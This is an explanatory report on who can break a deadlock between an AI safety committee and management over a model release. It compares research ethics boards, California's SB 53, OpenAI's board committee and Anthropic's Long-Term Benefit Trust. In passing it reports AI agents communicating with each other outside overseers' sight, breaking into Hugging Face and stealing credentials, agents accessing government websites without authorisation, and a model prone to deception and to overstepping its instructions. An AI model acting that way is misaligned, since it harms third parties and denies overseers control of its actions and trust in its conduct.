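# Breaking deadlocks between safety committees and management over AI model releases

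## What a deadlock over a model release is and what a rule for breaking it must settle

Companies that build advanced AI models test each new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they build safeguards against misuse. In some companies, a safety committee, which is a body inside or attached to the company, then has formal power over whether the company may release the model. A deadlock exists when the committee refuses or delays a release, management (the chief executive and the executives who report to the chief executive) still wants it, and neither gives way.

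In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model on 1 March. Its testers find that a patient user can still get past the filters that block questions about pathogens. The safety committee demands 60 more days of safeguards work. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough, knows that a competitor plans to launch in April, and wants to release the model this week. After several days of argument neither side has changed its position, and the release is deadlocked. The committee's refusal is a veto if it stands until the committee lifts it or another body with the right to do so sets it aside. An override is when that other body sets the refusal aside.

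Two other situations look similar. In the first, a group reviews the model and recommends against release, but the chief executive is free to ship it anyway. People may resign over such a decision, but there is no deadlock, because the company has already settled who decides. In the second, the committee itself is split, say two against two, so it has neither approved nor refused release, and its own voting rule has to settle the outcome. Under US rules for the boards that approve research on human subjects, for example, a study needs the votes of a majority of the members present, so a tie fails. A voting rule can settle a tie without an outside body, but a deadlock between committee and management usually needs one, since each side has already given its answer.

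### Who decides, by what standard, how fast, and what happens meanwhile

A rule for breaking a deadlock must settle who decides, what standard of review they apply, how long they have, and the default outcome, meaning what happens to the model while the dispute is undecided and if it is never decided.

The decider could be the company's full board of directors, a private neutral party both sides have accepted, or a public authority with legal power over the matter. Directors know the company and can see confidential test results the next morning, but they are less independent because they chose the chief executive and have to consider investors. An outsider is independent of both sides but may need two weeks to understand what the testers did.

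The standard of review is the question the decider must answer. Suppose the decider in the invented case concludes that 30 days of extra work would be enough. If the question is whether the committee was right, the answer is no, and the 60 days become 30. If the question is only whether the committee was unreasonable, the 60 days probably stand, because careful people could differ over 30 days or 60. To answer the first question, the decider must go through the technical evidence afresh. The second is quicker to answer, needs less expertise and favours the committee. If the rule doesn't state the standard, the two sides may end up arguing about that too during the deadlock.

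A time limit has force only if something happens when it expires. Under a rule that "the board shall decide within 14 days," the deadlock simply continues on day 15 if the board has not decided. If the rule is instead that "the objection lapses after 14 days," a board that does nothing lets management release the model.

### Why the default outcome matters most

If the safeguards work continues during the dispute and takes the full 60 days, the outcome for each side depends on the date of the decision and on the default.

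| Decision comes on | In favour of | If the model stays unreleased meanwhile | If the model may ship meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Management | Release on day 20 | Release on day 0, no interruption |
| Day 20 | Committee | Release on day 60 | Public for 20 days without the new safeguards, then withdrawn until day 60 |
| Day 60 | Either side | Release on day 60 | Public for 60 days without the new safeguards |

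In a dispute over a 60-day delay, a decision on day 60 comes too late to change anything. If the company held the model back, the committee has already had the full delay, even if the decider thinks it was wrong from the start. If the company released the model, management has already had its full head start, and the decider can only rule that the committee had been right. An earlier decision leaves a smaller version of the same problem. If management wins on day 20, it may already have lost 20 days, and if the committee wins, there may already have been 20 days of the exposure it objected to. Some exposure is also permanent, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, once it has published them for download.

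Delay favours the committee if the model stays unreleased during the dispute, and management if it may ship. The favoured side has a reason to ask for one more expert report, and it has a stronger bargaining position even before any decider has looked at the case. If release must wait for a ruling expected on day 50, a chief executive might well accept a 40-day delay as a compromise on day 1. These effects don't depend on how wise the decider is or how carefully the standard of review was drafted, which is why the default outcome matters more than the other three.

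The default has less effect as decisions get faster, and it would have almost none if the decider answered overnight. A company could also choose a default between full release and no release, such as releasing the model to a few vetted customers during the dispute.

### A veto with no override: research ethics boards

In American research on human subjects, institutional review boards have long held a veto that nobody in the institution can override. These boards are committees at universities and hospitals that check a study before it begins. The federal rules, published online in the eCFR, require each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Under section 46.112 of title 45, the institution's officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not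 approved.

All four design questions have answers here, mostly in the board's favour. The board decides whether a study may go ahead, using a list of criteria that includes whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the anticipated benefits. The provisions on board review set no deadline for a decision, and the study cannot begin without approval. The researcher gets procedural protections. The board can refuse a study only by a vote under the full, convened procedure, so a reviewer on the fast track for low-risk research may approve a study but not refuse it. The board must also give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.

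The American figures are old, but they show few refusals despite that much power on one side. In a 1984 study summarised in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, Rowan Chlebowski followed one teaching hospital's board for a year. It received 168 new protocols (study plans), disapproved none and deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of those and got approval, and they dropped the other four. When Robert Cleary surveyed political science departments in 1987, they reported 181 protocols cleared, 22 of them after changes, and none denied.

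Newer counts from abroad are also low. An Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 protocols between 2014 and 2018, or 2.4 percent, according to *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*. A Thai committee withheld approval from 2 percent of clinical studies and 1 percent of others between 2010 and 2013, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*. One board's figure is much higher. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* reports that 56 of 221 proposals went without approval over five years, though the board may not have refused all of them outright.

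Boards ask for changes instead. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) surveyed American boards about their work in 1995 and found that 73 percent of boards approved a quarter or fewer of their protocols as submitted. About 43 percent of investigators modified their protocols, and among those whose boards had raised issues that led to changes, 78 percent changed the consent form. One investigator complained that the board had "not made a single useful change in a protocol".

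Researchers also sometimes started studies without the board's approval. A third of the chairs in the survey by Bell and colleagues knew of at least one such case that year. Asked why this happens, 53 percent of chairs said investigators did not know they needed a review, and 46 percent said investigators did not think of their work as research. Neither reason suggests that investigators were openly defying a refusal.

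This is decent evidence that an absolute veto need not produce constant standoffs, because revising the plan is usually the applicant's easiest option. It applies only partly to AI. An ethics board mostly asks for small repairs to one of many studies. A safety committee would rule on a few releases a year, with a lot of money at stake in each, and 60 days of engineering is a bigger request than a clearer consent form.

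The arrangement also lets officials correct a board's mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three deliberately flawed protocols to 32 university boards, 22 of which took part. According to the National Academies summary, the boards' judgments varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Section 46.112 lets officials reject such designs after a board approves them. If a company copied the rule for its safety committee, its management would likewise be unable to reverse a mistaken refusal.

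### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the state's main law on the most advanced models. Its central provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Two of the ten subjects the framework must cover concern internal decisions. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and how it institutes internal governance practices to make sure the framework is carried out. The provision doesn't mention committees or vetoes, so a company can comply in full while the chief executive alone decides on every release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence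 Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) treats the law as a limited regime with a "disclosure-centered" approach.

The statute still has an indirect effect on deadlocks. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, a company that writes a committee veto into that document has a legal duty to respect it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The company can also remove the duty easily. A developer may change its framework so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so managers who were losing an argument with the committee could rewrite the rule first and explain afterwards. The public might not hear about the argument either, because the statute requires the report on a new model to cover the risk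 assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework, but does not list internal objections.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

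In the European Union, the AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply the EU's AI Office with frameworks that meet set criteria for risk management. Duties to publish, file, report or audit do not by themselves give a committee a veto over a release. This is separate from what a public authority could decide about a particular model.

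In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law require AI startups to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would be modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of publicly traded companies. They concede that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but argue that the safety concern is large enough to justify it.

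The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold management to the framework. It would have no power to hold back a model. Fan and Nguyen do not say what happens if the committee objects to a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, so their proposal would involve better-informed people but provide no rule for breaking a deadlock.

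### What developers have written for themselves

Because there is so little law on this, the answers have to come from the companies' own documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent.

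Release decisions scored better than most subjects. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for having a defined protocol to decide whether to go ahead. But the reviewers found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and judged that the chief executive keeps substantial discretion in most cases. A company can describe every step up to the decision in detail without saying what happens if someone objects.

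They found board-level risk committee oversight at only three of twelve developers, and only in part at one of those. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent on this criterion. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board receives the safety reports and approves the policy but has no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10 percent or less. Only G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee within management.

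These scores are for published documents, and a company may do more or less in private than it publishes. The documents also change. Between February and August 2025, xAI rewrote its framework so that "would" became "may" in several commitments, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores. If a veto exists only in such a document, the company can weaken it in the next revision.

The two high scorers also differ in a way their marks don't reflect. Naver's wording gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, so management needs approval before it can proceed. OpenAI's wording lets the board reverse a decision that management has already made.

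## OpenAI: a board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI has published two conflicting accounts of who can stop a release. Under its safety rules of April 2025, the chief executive decides and the board may step in afterwards. Under its October 2025 agreement with the state of California, a committee of directors may halt a release on its own authority. As far as outsiders can tell, both the rules and the agreement are still in force.

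### From test results to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the High threshold for any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

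Suppose the company with the leaky pathogen filters followed these rules. Its testers first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by hired experts, before it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. In this case, it would probably find the safeguards insufficient and recommend the 60 days of extra work.

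The recommendation goes to the company's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It need not wait for the staff group (the SAG), because "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group also has no veto, so the chief executive in the example could release the model this week with the group's objection on file, and there would be no deadlock.

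Other provisions tilt the process the same way. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. A chief executive could not invoke this clause before the rival's model is released.

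Leadership would find it hard to overrule the group in complete secrecy, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

The directors are last in the process. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework sets no deadline for the directors to act and does not require OpenAI to hold a release until they do. If they learned of a dispute late, the model could be public for weeks before they reversed the decision.

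### The rewrite OpenAI has promised

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites signs that Astra, an upcoming model, was reaching the Critical threshold for hacking, and a break-in by other unreleased OpenAI models into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused training for about two weeks.

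The old framework gave little guidance for a model as capable as Astra. It required OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model got that far. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for hacking under the existing text. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring and is run by lawyers at two nonprofits, objected that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have had standards ready, but credited it with recognising the problem.

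OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its April 2025 text by early December 2026. In late September it was still working on a framework for structured safety arguments that developers would have to make before continuing a training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers sandboxing, monitoring and other safeguards. The April 2025 text therefore remains the fullest public account of who decides on a release.

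OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, carries more legal weight because California's SB 53 obliges the company to follow it. It has no detailed release procedure of its own and refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision. It mentions the Safety and Security Committee only as a body that receives material updates "for oversight". The one document that OpenAI could be fined for violating under SB 53 therefore does not include the committee's power to halt a release.

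Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that, among other omissions, it lacks the commitment to stop developing Critical models. OpenAI's announcement said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applied parts of it to specific legal duties. The company can change either document without the committee's consent. The staff group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, so the chief executive has control over a rule that constrains his own decisions.

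### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove the company's directors. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, those of California and Delaware were in a strong position to ask for commitments.

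The California Attorney General (2025) recorded those commitments in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, whose paragraphs 8 to 11 cover safety. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors. The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee may require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases among that state's conditions.

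This power is broader than anything in the Preparedness Framework. The committee may refuse a model for other reasons even if it passes every test for weapons and hacking. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press that its concerns include chatbots' effects on people's mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The memorandum also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In the hypothetical case, directors could not consider the argument that a competitor will take customers in April. A chief executive could still argue for speed by claiming that the model would help doctors, or that a delay would let a more careless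 company take the lead, because both claims are about the mission.

### The clause that is missing

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum has a rule for breaking deadlocks over the staff, technology and other resources that the nonprofit may ask the company to supply. If the two cannot agree on what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the determination of the nonprofit's board "shall control". The memorandum has no such rule for releases. It does not cover cases where the chief executive releases a model despite the committee's refusal, or where the nonprofit's board disagrees with its own committee.

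| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | California memorandum, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a release | The chief executive or a designee, and the board by reversing their decision | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Grounds | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The mission alone |
| Deadline | None | None |
| The model during a dispute | Leadership may release it without waiting for the staff group | Not stated, though an approval right implies that the model waits |
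| Who may overrule a refusal | Leadership overrules the staff group | Not stated |

Releases arguably need no such clause, because a committee with a right of approval can block a release by withholding approval. That is the natural reading, and probably the one the attorneys general had in mind. It doesn't settle whether the nonprofit's full board can overrule the committee's refusal, or how many votes that would take. A board can ordinarily change the membership and powers of a committee it has created. The memorandum addresses this by requiring advance notice to the Attorney General of any material change in the committee's authority. It doesn't specify how many days' notice, though it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. Replacing two members might not count as a change in the committee's authority.

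The remedies would also be clumsy if the company openly ignored a refusal. The nonprofit could remove the company's directors, which would be fast but drastic, or sue under the contract. Disputes under the memorandum itself go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A lawsuit would probably outlast a disagreement over 60 days unless a judge granted an emergency order.

Some of the missing answers may be in documents that OpenAI has not published. The campaign Not For Private Gain asks for the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which set out the committee's authority, and for the language of the contract that grants the approval right. The Attorney General is entitled to a copy of that contract. The agreement on resources under paragraph 13 is not public either. The campaign also notes that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders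 can't tell which of its actions need the committee's approval.

### November 2023: a conflict without a procedure

OpenAI has had one conflict that its formal rules failed to settle. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, but OpenAI had no procedure to follow when employees and investors refused to accept the decision.

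After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire Altman and the colleagues who followed him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that he would come back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

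The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI. According to the company's summary of March 2024, it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although the dispute was not about a release, it is still the best evidence of what happens at OpenAI when people strongly resist the board's formal authority. The board had the right to decide but lost in less than a week, because the people it needed to run the company sided with the chief executive.

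The outcome of a standoff between the Safety and Security Committee and management could also depend on whom the employees supported. It might well go better for the committee, because refusing to release one model threatens the staff much less than losing their chief executive, and many of the people who could walk out are the researchers who test the models.

### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would not tell O'Brien in late 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit form. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models".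 He said the committee had also asked many times for information or data before its final review, and that some of those requests delayed the model too. Nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, he added.

The public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. But Kolter testified that a final review takes place before release and that the company waits for it, a detail the published rules leave out. In practice, then, the default seems to favour the committee, whatever the Preparedness Framework allows. The committee can also delay a model without refusing it by asking for more data, much as ethics boards for human research usually ask for changes instead of rejecting a study.

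The testimony is weaker evidence about deadlocks. If nobody pushed back, the two delays can't show who would have won a deadlock. Management may have agreed that the models weren't ready, or the committee may have asked only for delays it expected management to accept. Kolter is also describing his own committee's conduct.

The Hugging Face break-in raises a separate doubt because it involved models that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with each other while OpenAI was testing them, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and some of its monitoring had not been running on those tests. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that they did not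 need to be stopped.

The committee's remit includes model development, so it had the formal authority to demand changes. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI responded that the committee would oversee the investigation. California's Attorney General has also opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's compliance with the 2025 agreement. If the committee learns of a problem only when a model is ready for release, its veto comes too late to prevent harm during testing.

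### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported a delay, while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

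Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that the version had not quite met the bar. The Associated Press traced the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised and did not mention the board's committee. It is unclear who made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it would have been Altman or someone he had designated, acting on the staff group's advice, but the committee could have been involved without any public sign of it.

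Management had its own reasons for caution that month. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. The researchers and executives therefore seem to have agreed. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release over test results, at least under heavy public scrutiny, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if the chief executive still wanted the release. Jackson credited the company for the decision but called it "seemingly unilateral", and argued that a private company should not be the one to make such decisions.

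### Overlapping boards and part-time directors

Critics mainly question whether the committee's members are independent enough to refuse a release and whether they have the help they need to judge a model.

The nonprofit's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The committee had four members in November 2025, and all but Kolter sat on both boards. Altman had left the committee in 2024. If the full nonprofit board can overrule the committee, most of those voting would also be directors of the company that wants to release the model. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

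The agreements with the states partly address this. Directors who serve on both boards must consider only the mission in safety decisions and must attend annual training on their duties. The nonprofit also had a year to appoint a second director with no seat on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum. Christiano's expertise could matter more than his single vote, particularly in an argument over test results, but the memorandum does not require the second director to sit on the committee.

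The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Without such help, the committee depends on evidence prepared by the company's employees, who answer to management. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of its safety teams, the preparedness team, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

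Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the company does research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That is a reasonable account of where the engineers work, but critics complain that it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to check what the company does.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, was "cautiously optimistic" in 2025, provided the committee could hire staff. Paragraph 13 of the published rules requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement. If the committee still has no staff of its own, that may be because the nonprofit never insisted on them.

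## Anthropic: two approvers and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chief executive Dario Amodei and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no committee of directors that can halt a release. A group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors who supervise the chief executive, and in one situation it must also approve the company's analysis of the risks.

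### From risk report to release

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of its publicly available models and some models it uses only internally. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They then promptly share their decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Trust. An employee's written objection should therefore reach the directors, but only after the two have decided.

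Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each model, so many releases fall between two reports. Suppose the company with the leaky pathogen filters followed this policy and had published a Risk Report in January. It could release its new model in March and not publish another report until July. If the new model was significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, the company would also have to publish a separate analysis, but the policy sets out no steps for approving that analysis. The only explicit rule on who approves a single release is in the list of the officer's duties, which include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions".

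The two approvers have few fixed standards to apply. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic used to commit to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The Risk Report now has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. An officer who wants 60 more days could once have pointed to a missing safeguard that the rules required, but now usually has to win an argument about risks and benefits.

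Anthropic still makes some firm commitments, such as keeping its filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first generation of them. The officer could cite a broken promise if the new model's filters were weaker than the first generation, but not if they were just as strong and no longer enough for a more capable model.

### If the two approvers disagree

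The policy has no clause for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The wording suggests that each has a veto, since a joint determination requires both to agree. The officer's separate duty to approve releases also supports this reading. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, and could rule that the model can't be released while the two disagree. On that interpretation the default outcome favours the officer, with no deadline and nobody to appeal to.

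In practice the officer's position is probably weaker. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" without stating who makes the appointment, how long it lasts, or whether the chief executive may replace the officer during a dispute. A chief executive with that power could use it to end a deadlock quickly.

Several provisions would make this awkward. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the officer. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. The chief executive would also struggle to change the rule first, because changes must be proposed jointly with the officer and approved by the board after it consults the Trust. Read literally, the policy lets the officer block an amendment by refusing to join the proposal.

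An unresolved dispute would most naturally go to the board, which already supervises the chief executive. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, names two directors on a board committee for safety and risk: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role and has no step for sending a disagreement to the directors or defining the question they would answer.

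The law may not help the officer either. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers its duties under California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Unless that framework also requires two approvals, the state probably could not fine Anthropic for proceeding without them.

### When the argument rests on rivals' models

The policy has a stricter rule for marginal risk analysis, its term for the argument that a company's model adds relatively little danger given the models others release anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

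In the hypothetical case, the chief executive might defend the release by arguing that the filters are good enough. That is a claim about the model itself, so the usual two approvers suffice. If the chief executive argues instead that a competitor's equally leaky model will be public in April, the argument rests on a comparison and the stricter rule applies. A chief executive who expected the Trust to object would have a reason to make only the first argument. The policy doesn't name anyone to decide when a comparison plays a "major role", so that judgement probably falls to the officer.

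If the board approves the report and the Trust refuses, Anthropic lacks an approval it needs, and the policy provides no casting vote, deadline or outside decision-maker. Management could do the extra safeguards work, or rebuild its case so that the comparison matters less. It could also ask the board to amend the policy, if the officer joined the proposal. The board has to consult the Trust about amendments but doesn't need its consent, so it could remove the Trust's right to refuse even if the trustees objected. The Trust could respond by replacing directors.

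If the Trust approves and the board refuses, the result is the same stalemate. The Trust cannot approve on the board's behalf, though it could elect directors who would. Trustees whose job is to protect the public seem very unlikely to do that to speed up a release.

The rule is also weak because the two bodies approve the Risk Report and not the release. The report covers models that are already public. If the Trust refused to approve a report on a model that had been on sale for six weeks, the policy would not clearly oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model, so the stalemate would favour management.

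### Who sits on the Trust and whom it elects

As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it, the Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four on 21 October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
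- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. None of the four trustees has a background in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, wrote that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of safety expertise matters more for judging whether a pathogen filter needs 30 or 60 more days than for choosing directors.

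The Trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which has no economic value. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, states that this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. In early October that meant four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. The trustees had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Common stockholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

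Accounts differ on whether the Trust can do more than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the registration document denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if blocking means refusing a Risk Report that relies on rivals' models, the only veto over safety decisions that the published policy gives the Trust.

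### Who can overrule the Trust

Under provisions that Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's outside lawyers wrote that the required share grows over time because the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

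The exact thresholds have been hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the figure at 75 percent of voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock, or alternatively majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. An AI model that checked the entry only partly confirmed it, and the figure applied only until November 2025. Loops found nothing in the company's charter that lets stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

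Just before its planned share sale closes, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders control. This share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

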